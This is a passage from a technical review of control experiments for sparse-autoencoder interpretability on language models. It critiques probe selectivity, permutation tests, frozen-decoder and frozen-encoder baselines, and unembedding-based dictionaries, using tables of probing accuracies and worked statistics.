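These are cross-validation scores. Always answering "noun" would be right about 17% of the time, so the classifier does only slightly better with 498 random latents than with no information. Bondielli and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the selected latents are relevant to parts of speech. They are probably right, but the control exaggerates the contrast. They selected latents partly for being active on 95% of a tag's words, whereas a random latent from a dictionary this large is inactive on nearly every word. A classifier that receives mostly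 zeros will do badly whatever those latents represent. A fairer comparison would use random latents that fire about as often as the selected ones.

The selected latents are also often active on words with other tags. On new text from the same collection, at least one latent in a tag's list is usually active on 95% or more of the tag's words. To measure how exclusive a list is, Bondielli and colleagues divide its rate of activity on its own tag by the sum of all 17 lists' rates on words with that tag. The average is 0.27, where 1 would mean that only the tag's own list is active and 0.06 that all lists are equally active. In simple constructed sentences such as "I see the dog", the lists found 94% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags they indicated were correct. Some of the errors come from latents that respond to the first word of any sentence. When Bondielli and colleagues put "1."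 in front of a sentence, these latents fired on the number instead of on "I".

### Other meanings of "selectivity"

Bondielli and colleagues describe latents that fire on many kinds of word as "less selective". SAE researchers often use "selective" this way, and this meaning is unrelated to control tasks. A latent that fires only on the word "the" is very selective in this sense, but a probe that reads it could have high or low selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's sense, depending on the task and the control labels.

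*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026), a study of SAEs for models that store their memory in a matrix, uses "selectivity" in a third way. It reports a selectivity of 0.9953 for a control that writes a random matrix into that memory. The number appears to be the overlap between the model's top outputs with and without the random write, so a value near 1 means that the write changed almost nothing. This measure uses no probe or labels. A selectivity score from an SAE paper is therefore comparable with the ones here only if it is a difference between two probe accuracies.

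### Delta selectivity and the standard benchmarks

The other study that trains probes on latents with random labels is an undated preprint by Doshi, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Delta Selectivity*. It covers every layer of two small Pythia models, with SAEs of 32,768 and 65,536 latents, and 14 yes-or-no facts about people, such as whether a named athlete plays baseball. Doshi ran the control on both the latents and the original activations, which Bondielli and colleagues did not, and defined

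delta selectivity = selectivity on SAE latents − selectivity on original activations

A negative value is meant to show that the SAE has lost information about the fact.

The control labels are the real labels shuffled, so class sizes stay the same. If every example gets its own random label, both control scores should be at chance on held-out data. They then cancel, and delta selectivity is just the difference in accuracy on the real labels. If the probes were scored on their training data, the control scores would mostly reflect how many inputs each probe has, and the SAE probe has over 40 times as many. Doshi doesn't say which data the scores come from. The design also treats the tokens of a name as separate examples. If those tokens share a random label and are divided between the training and test sets, some memorisation could carry over to the test scores.

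Doshi's results don't show whether the latents are selective, because Doshi publishes no selectivity scores, only correlations between delta selectivity and the SAE's reconstruction error. The correlation is 0.05 over all layers, models and facts, but within the smaller model it ranges from 0.93 for baseball to −0.84 for political party. This suggests that reconstruction error poorly predicts what a probe can read. Mehrafarin and Konstas do report selectivity scores for their probes on original activations, and find that all 50 probes in their main comparison beat the control that shuffles labels within each position.

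Neither of the standard benchmarks, SAEBench and SAE-Probes, subtracts a control score. Chanin checked these benchmarks with two altered SAEs but kept the original labels. A random-label run would take little extra compute, since the latents are already computed and only the ranking and the final probe have to be redone.

The published evidence on the selectivity of probes on SAE latents consists of one set of scores, from one SAE on one model, for a task in which the word alone is usually enough to determine the answer.

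### Permutation tests on single latents

Some researchers shuffle labels to test whether a latent's link to a label could be due to chance. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked for latents that are more active when a chatbot answers introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, than when it gives recipes or explains car engines. They split the answers at random 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference in mean activation for any latent in the dictionary. These maxima averaged 1.43, compared with 31.55 for the real split.

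Taking the maximum each time repeats the search over the dictionary, so the test accounts for the number of latents without a separate correction. However, the answers came from only 40 prompts, with 50 or 100 answers to each, and answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. Shuffling whole prompts would be a stricter test. The gap is so large that the result would probably hold, but it would only show that some latent distinguishes the two groups of answers, which differ in almost every way.

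In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences. They reversed the usual direction of a probe and tried to predict where in a protein each latent is active from the local shape of the folded chain. To test a prediction, they shuffled the active positions within each protein 100 times, keeping their number the same, and rescored the prediction.

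With 10,240 tests, about 500 latents would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Setlur and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 × i / m

The first i latents count as significant, and on average at most 5% of them should be false discoveries. By this standard, local shape predicts 84% of latents at layer 2, 93% at layer 4 and 94% at layer 6.

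The number of shuffles limits what this procedure can find. With the p-value formula that Alve uses, 100 shuffles can't give a value below 1/101, or about 0.0099. For that value to pass, i/m has to be at least 0.198, so a layer would have either no significant latents or at least 2,028. This is harmless when most latents pass, but the procedure would miss a small group of real ones.

Setlur and colleagues also kept the trained predictor fixed while they shuffled, so the shuffles left out the training step, which had used the labels. As a check, they retrained it for every shuffle at layer 4, and the number of significant latents fell by only about 0.3%. A more serious concern is that neighbouring positions have similar shapes, and a latent may well be active on several in a row. Shuffling positions one by one breaks up these runs, which makes the shuffled scores vary too little and the real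 score look more unusual than it is. Shifting each protein's whole pattern of activity along the chain would preserve the runs. Setlur and colleagues also point out that a predictor can be significantly better than chance and still be poor, because latents are active at only about 1% of positions.

Another way to control for the search is to randomise the latents instead of the labels. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, took the 512 most active latents of an SAE on a small Pythia model and generated an artificial copy of each, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have roughly the same correlations as the real latents, but no link to the label, which was whether a film review was positive. A logistic regression received both sets, and each latent's score was

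W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

A latent with no link of its own to the label is equally likely to score above or below zero, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive scores are false. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, 129 latents passed.

A latent can fail the test because its link is weak or because another latent carries the same information, so Enkhbayar's inference that the other 75% are noise or spurious doesn't follow. The 10% guarantee is also doubtful, since it requires knockoffs that follow the same distribution as the latents. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero.

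None of these corrections protects against a stable confound. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared 24,576 latents on prompts where GPT-2 succeeded or failed at completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". After the Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false discovery, 146 latents passed. The strongest had a label about cryptographic keys. It fired almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 93.3% of those prompts but on 7.5% of the rest. Removing the latent's contribution didn't improve GPT-2's performance, and the latent ranked first in only one of five runs with newly generated prompts.

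As with the full stops in ChatGPT's writing, shuffling the labels separately for each object would have exposed the confound, but shuffling them across all 300 prompts would not have.

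## Experiments that freeze the autoencoder at random values

A control can also keep the real labels and limit what the SAE learns. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested three frozen baselines, which are SAEs whose encoder or decoder directions stay at or near their random starting values throughout training. They reasoned that if a probe score reflects learned features, a fully trained SAE should clearly beat these baselines. According to their abstract, the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 on sparse probing against 0.72 for the trained SAEs. "Match" overstates the result, and in two of the three baselines the part of the SAE that a probe reads is still free to learn.

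### What each baseline freezes

Each latent j has an encoder direction w_j (row j of W_enc) and a decoder direction d_j (column j of W_dec). Both start at random values, and ordinary training changes both.

| Baseline | Encoder directions | Decoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder | Learn freely | Keep their random starting values |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Learn freely | Can move, but only while their cosine with the start is at least 0.8 |
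| Frozen Encoder | Keep their random starting values | Learn freely |

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, any direction that leaves the permitted range moves back to the edge of that range after each training step. The Frozen Encoder still learns each latent's activation threshold, so training can change how often a latent fires, but not what kind of activation vector makes it fire.

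The Soft-Frozen Decoder came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE's reconstructions already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. Korznikov and colleagues suggested that SAEs might be in a "lazy training" regime, in which a network reduces its error through small adjustments that barely change what its units represent. They published measurements of the directions only for the first 10% of training, so we can't tell how far the directions had moved by the end.

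The random starting directions come from one of two distributions. Under iso, every direction is equally likely. Under cov, the directions come from a normal distribution with the same covariance as a sample of real activations, so they tend to lie where the activations vary most. A cov dictionary is therefore random but already contains some information about the model. The main results use cov for the Frozen Decoder and iso for the other two baselines.

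### The training set-up

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of two open models, at layers 12 and 19 (of 26) in Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 (of 32) in Llama 3 8B. Each SAE had 32 latents for every entry in the activation vector, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Training used 500 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and took about 12 hours on one high-end GPU. The baselines used the same data order and training settings as the trained SAEs.

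The detailed probing results cover two SAE designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero.

Korznikov and colleagues used SAEBench's method and tasks for the probing. They varied L0 from 80 to 320, with one training run per setting. In these single runs, the gaps between baselines and trained SAEs at k = 1 ranged from 0.001 to 0.07, and at an L0 of 225 the Frozen Decoder and the trained BatchTopK SAE both scored 0.70. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds at an L0 of 160, so those results are the most reliable.

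### Probing scores at an L0 of 160

Each cell gives the mean accuracy with one latent and then with five.

| Model and layer | SAE design | Trained | Frozen Decoder | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | BatchTopK | 0.721 / 0.849 | 0.692 / 0.797 | 0.659 / 0.723 | 0.638 / 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | JumpReLU | 0.704 / 0.843 | 0.694 / 0.790 | 0.672 / 0.735 | 0.635 / 0.747 |
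| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | BatchTopK | 0.806 / 0.900 | 0.730 / 0.818 | 0.758 / 0.823 | 0.722 / 0.812 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | JumpReLU | 0.813 / 0.900 | 0.727 / 0.825 | 0.736 / 0.858 | 0.701 / 0.795 |
| Llama 3 8B, 16 | BatchTopK | 0.766 / 0.874 | 0.689 / 0.771 | 0.752 / 0.848 | 0.713 / 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B, 16 | JumpReLU | 0.798 / 0.882 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.768 / 0.842 | 0.682 / 0.766 |

The 0.500 for the JumpReLU Frozen Decoder on Llama comes from a failed baseline. Its reconstructions explained none of the variance, and its latents evidently gave the probe no useful information. With iso directions, the same baseline trained normally and scored 0.685 and 0.771. The failed baseline shows that a probe without any information scores 0.500 on these tasks, with no variation between seeds. This is strong evidence that SAEBench's classes are balanced and that chance is 0.5.

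Korznikov and colleagues express each gap as a percentage of the trained SAE's accuracy. For BatchTopK at layer 12, the best baseline is 4.0% behind at k = 1. This makes the gap look small, because a probe gets 0.5 by guessing. On the same scale, a probe that only guesses would be just 31% behind. It is more informative to ask how much of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing the control keeps, which is its retained share:

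retained share = (control accuracy − 0.5) / (trained accuracy − 0.5)

For the Frozen Decoder in the first row, the share is 0.192 / 0.221, or about 87%. The other shares are below, first for one latent and then for five.

| Model and layer | SAE design | Frozen Decoder | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | BatchTopK | 87% / 85% | 72% / 64% | 62% / 66% |
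| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | JumpReLU | 95% / 85% | 84% / 69% | 66% / 72% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | BatchTopK | 75% / 80% | 84% / 81% | 73% / 78% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | JumpReLU | 73% / 81% | 75% / 90% | 64% / 74% |
| Llama 3 8B, 16 | BatchTopK | 71% / 72% | 95% / 93% | 80% / 80% |
| Llama 3 8B, 16 | JumpReLU | failed | 90% / 90% | 61% / 70% |

These shares are imprecise. For example, the 87% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with three seeds. Even so, every baseline that trained properly keeps more than 60%, but not all, of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

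The shares also cast doubt on Korznikov and colleagues' suggestion that frozen SAEs are worse at combining complementary features, which they based on the gaps being wider with five latents than with one. Most of the raw gaps do widen. For the BatchTopK Frozen Encoder at layer 12, for example, the gap grows from 8.3 to 11.8 points. But the trained SAE's advantage over guessing also grows, from 22.1 to 34.9 points, so the share of that advantage the frozen SAE retains rises slightly. Across the table, the share rises about as often as it falls.

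The Soft-Frozen Decoder gives the least consistent results. It keeps at least 90% of the advantage on Llama but only 64% with five latents in the first row. There it scores lower on probing than the Frozen Decoder, even though it has more freedom and explains 79% of the variance, compared with the Frozen Decoder's 57%. Reconstruction quality is evidently a poor guide to probing scores, as Doshi also found.

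### Whether the baselines match

The paper's significance tests don't support the claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues compared the two in 30 cases at k = 1, covering two SAE designs, three model layers and five combinations of baseline and starting directions. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 cases. One of those 21 comparisons was with the failed baseline on Llama, which any working SAE would beat.

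They report no tests for k = 5, but their published means and standard deviations are enough to run one. A one-sided Welch t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances, also gives 21 significant cases at k = 1. At k = 5 it gives 28 out of 30, and both exceptions are Soft-Frozen Decoders on Llama. This calculation is unpublished and doesn't correct for the number of tests. The 30 cases also share six trained SAEs, so they are not independent. But the pattern is clear enough that the baselines can't be called equal to trained SAEs on probing.

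The nine remaining cases at k = 1 don't establish equality either. In the comparison that the abstract reports as 0.69 and 0.72, the gap is 0.029, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.025 to 0.083. The true gap could be zero, or large enough to lower the retained share to about 62%.

The abstract also picks the best baseline separately for each measure. The baseline scores 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90 on an automated test of how well a written description predicts a latent's activity. On a test of editing facts inside the model, they score 0.73 and 0.72. No single baseline achieves all the scores in the abstract. For BatchTopK at layer 12, the probing score of 0.69 comes from the Frozen Decoder, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which does best on editing, scores 0.66 on probing.

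### A probe reads the encoder

Sparse probing uses the latents' activations, which the encoder computes without the decoder once training is over. The Frozen Decoder fixes only the decoder, so training can still adjust the whole encoder that produces the probe's input. At Gemma's size, the encoder matrix has about 170 million weights.

How a frozen decoder affects the encoder is visible in the training rule. When latent j is active on a token with activation vector x, and x̂ is the reconstruction, gradient descent changes the latent's encoder direction w_j by an amount proportional to

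(d_j · (x − x̂)) x

The bracket is a single number that measures how much of the remaining error lies along d_j. The frozen direction therefore determines how strongly each token counts, but the rule adds a multiple of the token's real activation vector to w_j. Over 500 million tokens, an encoder direction can move far from its random start and come to reflect regularities in the data. A good score for the Frozen Decoder shows that probing doesn't require learned decoder directions, but not that the latents are random or meaningless.

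The Frozen Encoder comes much closer to a control with random features. Before the threshold is applied, the value of latent j is w_j · x plus an offset, where w_j is random. Training still sets the thresholds, which matter because a latent that is always or never active is useless to a probe. Apart from the thresholds, the probe receives projections of the activation vector onto random directions.

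The decoder matters little here, as an odd result at layer 12 illustrates. The JumpReLU Frozen Encoder with cov directions had an explained variance of −0.017, so its reconstructions were slightly worse than always predicting the average activation. With iso directions, it explained 61% of the variance. Yet the one-latent probe scored 0.652 with cov and 0.635 with iso.

Comparing the Frozen Decoder and Frozen Encoder gives a rough idea of how much encoder training helps when the decoder is random. The comparison is fairest when both start from iso directions.

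| Accuracy at k = 1, iso directions | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 12, BatchTopK | 0.669 | 0.638 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12, JumpReLU | 0.702 | 0.635 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 19, BatchTopK | 0.709 | 0.722 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 19, JumpReLU | 0.727 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3 8B, 16, BatchTopK | 0.709 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3 8B, 16, JumpReLU | 0.685 | 0.682 |

Training the encoder adds 3 to 7 points at layer 12 but almost nothing on Llama. The objection that the Frozen Decoder can learn useful latents is therefore strongest at layer 12, where the paper's headline numbers come from. On Llama, both baselines do about as well as random projections, and the fully trained SAE scores 5 to 12 points higher than they do.

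### How far a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction move

Korznikov and colleagues argue mathematically that the Soft-Frozen Decoder can't have learned meaningful directions. Each decoder direction must stay inside a spherical cap, the region of directions whose cosine with the starting direction is at least 0.8. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such caps cover almost none of the possible directions. For a feature that points in an arbitrary direction, they bound the probability of its falling inside any of the 73,728 caps by

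73,728 × exp(−2,304 × 0.8² / 2) ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻³¹⁶

They infer that the SAE must get its scores by combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments".

The calculation is correct for an exact match with the feature, but a direction doesn't have to match a feature exactly to be useful. Let d₀ be the starting direction and u any direction at right angles to it. The constraint permits

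d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its start and 0.6 with u. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√2,304, or about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations from what chance would give. The permitted movement is an angle of up to 37 degrees, and the learned part of d can be three-quarters as long as the random part. That is hardly a vanishingly small adjustment.

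Several latents can do better together. Suppose that five latents with unrelated starting directions all learn the same u and are active at equal strength. Their sum contains 5 × 0.6 = 3 units of u, while the random parts point in different directions and add up to a length of only 0.8 × √5, or about 1.8. The cosine between the sum and u is then

3 / √(3² + 1.8²) ≈ 0.86

This is above the 0.8 threshold that Korznikov and colleagues use to decide whether an SAE has recovered a feature. An SAE with 160 active latents per token has enough of them to form such groups. Nobody has shown that Soft-Frozen SAEs do this, but the spherical-cap argument doesn't rule it out. The argument also applies only to the decoder, and this baseline's encoder is unconstrained.

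### How random directions carry real information

The Frozen Encoder keeps 61% to 80% of the trained SAE's advantage at k = 1, even though its directions are random. An earlier version of the paper attributed the success of frozen SAEs to the size of the dictionary, reasoning that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance. Held-out scoring rules out latents that only happen to match the training labels. A random direction that happens to lie partly along a real difference between the classes can explain the scores, because that correlation is just as strong on new texts.

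An idealised calculation, which is not a published result, shows how it works. Let δ be the difference between the average activation vector of French texts and that of other texts. Suppose that individual texts vary around their class average with the same standard deviation σ in each of the D dimensions. Along a random direction w, the two class averages differ by w · δ, which is typically about |δ| / √D, and the spread within each class is still σ. In units of that spread, the typical separation is

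s = |δ| / (σ√D)

The separation along δ is √D times larger than along a typical random direction. For Gemma-2-2B, √D is 48, so a difference that is obvious along δ is faint along a typical random one.

The search then finds the directions with the strongest traces. Among 73,728 random directions, the best has a separation of about 4.5s on average. If both classes follow normal distributions, a threshold halfway between their means correctly labels a fraction Φ(separation / 2) of the texts, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe can combine evidence from five directions whose noise is nearly independent.

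| s | Along δ | Typical random direction | Best random direction | Best five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88% | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| 0.10 | 99% | 52% | 59% | 68% |
| 0.16 | over 99.9% | 53% | 64% | 77% |
| 0.20 | over 99.9% | 54% | 67% | 83% |

All these accuracies hold on new texts, because δ is a property of the language model's activations on French and other texts in general. The search also works well with SAEBench's 4,000 training texts, which are enough to measure the difference between class averages to within about 0.03σ. This error is small compared with a typical true difference of 0.1σ or more.

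The Frozen Encoder's actual scores for BatchTopK at layer 12 are 64% and 73%, close to the row for s = 0.16. This agreement shouldn't be taken too literally, because SAEBench averages over 35 tasks of varying difficulty and real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. But the agreement shows that random projections could produce scores like these even when a linear probe along δ would identify the concept almost perfectly.

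The Frozen Encoder also sets most of its projections to zero, which loses some information. Without the thresholds, 73,728 random projections would be more than enough to recover a vector with 2,304 entries exactly. With an L0 of 160, an average latent is active on about 0.22% of tokens, which means its projection must be more than about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. If a concept such as French text raised the projection by 0.2 standard deviations, the latent would be active on about 0.40% of French tokens, nearly twice the average rate. Averaging over the tokens of a text makes this difference easier to detect.

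In this calculation, the size of the dictionary matters less than the original explanation implied. In the row for s = 0.16, 2,304 random directions, one per entry of the activation vector, would give about 62%, compared with 64% for 73,728. Using ten times as many latents as the SAE has would add less than 2 points. SAEBench's baseline of raw residual-stream entries, which also has 2,304 candidates, scored 0.65. Most of the Frozen Encoder's success is probably due to how clearly the language model's activations already separate the classes in these tasks.

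### An earlier frozen decoder

Frozen SAEs had done badly in a study two years earlier. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 Small names the recipient at the end of sentences such as "John gave a book to", the task that Moghadasi and Ghaderi also used. They trained small SAEs on the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that GPT-2 uses for this task. Each SAE had 1,024 latents for activations with 64 entries. As a baseline, they trained versions whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values.

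Makelov and colleagues tested the SAEs by using their latents to change one fact in GPT-2's activations, such as which name should come next. A search procedure chose a few latents to remove and a few to add so that the edited activation came as close as possible to the activation from a different sentence. The researchers then measured how often GPT-2 made the same prediction with the edited activation as with the other sentence's real activation. The frozen-decoder SAEs did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the same sentences.

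This contrast with probing makes sense because an edit adds and subtracts decoder directions, so random directions make it less effective, whereas a probe never uses them. The contrast also shows that some tests can distinguish a frozen decoder from a trained one.

However, Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on general web text were no better at the edits than the frozen-decoder SAEs, and often needed to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect. The comparison is unequal because the frozen-decoder SAEs were trained on the exact sentences in the test and the general ones were not. Makelov and colleagues also say they did not tune their SAEs exhaustively. Still, training on the test sentences seems to have compensated for random decoder directions.

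### The narrower conclusion and the protocol

Korznikov and colleagues draw a more limited conclusion in the revised version of their paper. They had earlier suggested that probing works "likely not because SAEs learn meaningful features", and that the editing results undermine claims that SAEs find causally meaningful features. They now say only that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" meaningful features, wording that also appears in the abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* in the ICML 2026 listing. The revision's abstract also mentions a synthetic experiment in which most SAE designs missed most of the known features.

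An accuracy of 0.72 on its own is weak evidence that training found the right directions, because the Frozen Encoder's latents measure random directions and a probe on them still gets well over half of the trained SAE's advantage. The broader claim that the trained SAE learned nothing meaningful is much harder to defend. Defending it would mean ignoring the trained SAE's lead over the Frozen Encoder, which is 5 to 12 points with one latent and 8 to 12 with five. It would also require showing that the Frozen Decoder and Soft-Frozen Decoder contain no meaningful latents. If their encoders learned some, their good scores would be correct results rather than false alarms.

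For anyone who uses standard metrics to argue that a new SAE design learns meaningful features, Korznikov and colleagues recommend four steps.

1. Train all three frozen baselines alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings. Use cov directions for the Frozen Decoder and iso directions for the other two.
2. Score the new SAE and the baselines on every metric that the argument relies on.
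3. Use several random seeds where possible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Interpret the gap on each metric separately, without combining them into one pass or fail.

The fourth step matters most for probing, where the Frozen Encoder deserves more weight than the other two baselines. Guessing alone scores 0.5, which can make a gap between scores look small. Reporting the Frozen Encoder's retained share would avoid this problem.

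Following the first step exactly for JumpReLU on Llama produces the failed Frozen Decoder, which has an accuracy of 0.500. Almost any SAE would look good by comparison, so an experimenter should check that each baseline reconstructs at least part of the activations, and switch to iso directions if the Frozen Decoder does not. At 12 GPU-hours per SAE, training the new design and its three baselines with three seeds each would take about 144 GPU-hours, four times as much as training the new design alone.

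## Dictionaries built without training and latents drawn at random

A frozen SAE still needs a training run. Other controls use less compute by taking a dictionary directly from the language model's weights, or by drawing latents at random from an SAE that is already trained. An older baseline probes single entries of the residual stream and needs no SAE, but it has far fewer candidates to choose from.

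### A dictionary from the unembedding matrix

The last step in a language model multiplies the final activation vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score as the possible next one. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, built a dictionary from this matrix alone. They subtracted each column's average over the vocabulary and kept only the sign of what remained, so each token became a string of pluses and minuses. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, each string has 2,560 signs.

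1. Starting from one token, such as "France", they find the 60 tokens whose signs agree with it most often. These include cities such as Paris and Rome and countries such as Spain and Germany.
2. They look for the dimensions on which these neighbours disagree, and cluster the neighbours by their signs there. This separates the capitals from the countries.
3. They drop clusters with fewer than eight tokens, and clusters whose signs are hardly more alike than those of a random group of the same size.
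4. For each remaining cluster, they list the dimensions on which its share of positive signs differs from the rest of the vocabulary's by at least 50 percentage points, and note the typical sign on each. This list is one concept.
5. They repeat this for every token and merge concepts whose tokens largely overlap.

To read a concept from an activation vector h, they subtract a fixed average μ and compute

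a_c(h) = share of the concept's listed dimensions on which h − μ has the expected sign

This number takes the place of a latent's activation. For the probing test, Nalagatla and colleagues merged the concepts down to 16,000. The SAE they compared them with had 16,384 latents, so the two probes had almost the same number of candidates.

### How it compares with a trained SAE

The trained SAE reads Gemma 3 4B's residual stream at layer 25 of 34. Nalagatla and colleagues reimplemented SAEBench's probing procedure and ran it on datasets of news topics, languages and professions, and on DBpedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries by subject. They used three random seeds per dataset and the same texts for both dictionaries.

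| k | Trained SAE | Unembedding dictionary | Difference (95% interval) | Retained share, published | Retained share if chance is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.837 | −0.054 (± 0.028) | 92% | 86% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.880 | −0.041 (± 0.019) | 94% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.921 | −0.020 (± 0.008) | 97% | 96% |
| 10 | 0.947 | 0.936 | −0.011 (± 0.005) | 98% | 98% |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.945 | −0.004 (± 0.003) | 99% | 99% |
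| 50 | 0.944 | 0.946 | +0.002 (± 0.006) | 100% | 100% |

The published shares depend on a chance level that the paper doesn't state. They fit a chance level of about 0.2, which would be right for choosing among five equally common classes, but the paper describes a separate yes-or-no probe for each class, for which chance is at least 0.5. With chance at 0.5, the share at k = 1 falls to 86%, and unequal classes would lower it further. The one-concept probe misclassifies 16.3% of texts and the one-latent probe 10.9%.

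The tie at k = 50 is weak evidence about individual concepts. The SAE's accuracy has stopped rising by then, so both probes are probably close to the best that a linear probe can do on these tasks. Any dictionary that preserves most of the information should reach that accuracy if k is large enough. Small k is a better test of whether single units match concepts, and the SAE generally leads there. Its lead is largest on languages, where two latents give an accuracy of 0.999, but on professions the two dictionaries are indistinguishable at every k. Nalagatla and colleagues point out that their concepts are groups of related tokens, so no single one represents a sports article as a whole and a probe has to add several together.

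Google trained a separate SAE for each layer of the model, but the unembedding dictionary is the same at every layer. The next table shows the unembedding dictionary's lead or deficit at four layers, in percentage points. An asterisk means the 95% interval includes zero.

| Layer | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3.2* | −6.9 | −7.2 | −3.2 |
| 19 | −0.2* | −2.4 | −1.5 | −0.1* |
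| 25 | −5.4 | −2.0 | −1.1 | +0.2* |
| 32 | −7.3 | −2.6 | −1.2 | +0.3* |

The near-tie at layer 19 with k = 1 is less impressive because the SAE's accuracy there is only 0.797, compared with 0.891 at layer 25. At layer 5, the unembedding dictionary falls further behind as k grows from 1 to 10. This makes sense if early layers have the least in common with the matrix that produces the model's output.

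The choice of μ matters about as much as the choice of layer. On two of the datasets, the dictionary was 5.9 points behind the SAE at k = 1 when μ was the average over tokens run through the model one at a time, but only 1.8 points behind when μ was the average over running text. With an average from Wikipedia, which shares no text with the test data, the gap was 1.4 points. One vector measured from unlabelled text therefore removes most of the SAE's lead on these datasets.

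Nalagatla and colleagues repeated the test against an SAE with 262,144 latents, sixteen times as many as before, and found no significant difference at any k. But they used only news topics and professions, which leaves out the language task where the smaller SAE had its largest lead.

### Untrained but not random

The unembedding dictionary requires no training of its own, but it comes from a matrix that the language model learned during pretraining. When Nalagatla and colleagues ran their discovery procedure on models with random weights, it found no concepts in Gemma or Qwen and one in Mistral, a group of unrelated words including "widely" and "itched". The probing result is therefore evidence that a high score doesn't require SAE training, but not that it requires no learned structure. The random directions in Korznikov and colleagues' Frozen Encoder are a better test of whether learned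 structure is needed. They kept 61% to 80% of the trained SAE's advantage at k = 1, though on other models and a different set of tasks.

Nalagatla and colleagues report no random version of their dictionary for the probing test, so we can't tell how much of its score comes from the content of the unembedding matrix. A simple way to make one would be to shuffle the 2,560 dimensions in the same way for every concept. This would preserve the concepts' sizes and overlaps but remove their connection to the model's activations. Any remaining accuracy would come from the search over 16,000 sign patterns.

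The unembedding dictionary is also less sparse than an SAE. On an unrelated token, about half of a concept's signs will match by chance, so its value is near 0.5, whereas most SAE latents are exactly zero. Nearly every token therefore adds a little evidence to the average over a text, and an SAE's thresholds would remove most of that evidence. This lack of sparsity may explain some of the unembedding dictionary's success.

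SAE training has a clearer benefit for erasing a concept. In a second test, Nalagatla and colleagues removed units linked to one class and measured how much more performance fell for that class's probe than for the other probes. Removing one SAE latent gave a difference of 1.6 points, while removing one sign-based concept gave none. When 50 units were removed, the concepts gave the larger difference, 4.4 points compared with 2.7 for the SAE. These concepts came from activations at the SAE's layer because concepts from the unembedding matrix did worse.

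### Twenty latents at random

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained SAE but draws the control latents at random instead of searching for them. It compares probes on 20 random active latents, averaged over five draws, to probes on the 20 latents with the highest mutual information. The tasks are classifying sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in Amazon reviews, the topic of news articles and the emotion in short messages.

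The comparison also includes the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most. In the middle layers of many models, a few very large values make PC1 account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. A probe on PC1 alone tests whether this direction could explain the scores.

| Accuracy (%) | Latents in the SAE | 1 selected latent | 20 selected latents | 20 random latents | Full activation | PC1 alone |
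|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3,072 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 47.8 | 80.0 | 38.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 55.6 | 73.7 | 48.0 | 79.2 | 38.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 56.4 | 78.8 | 46.8 | 83.9 | 38.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 59.7 | 79.0 | 45.7 | 86.0 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16,384 | 58.2 | 79.4 | 45.5 | 86.4 | 38.4 |
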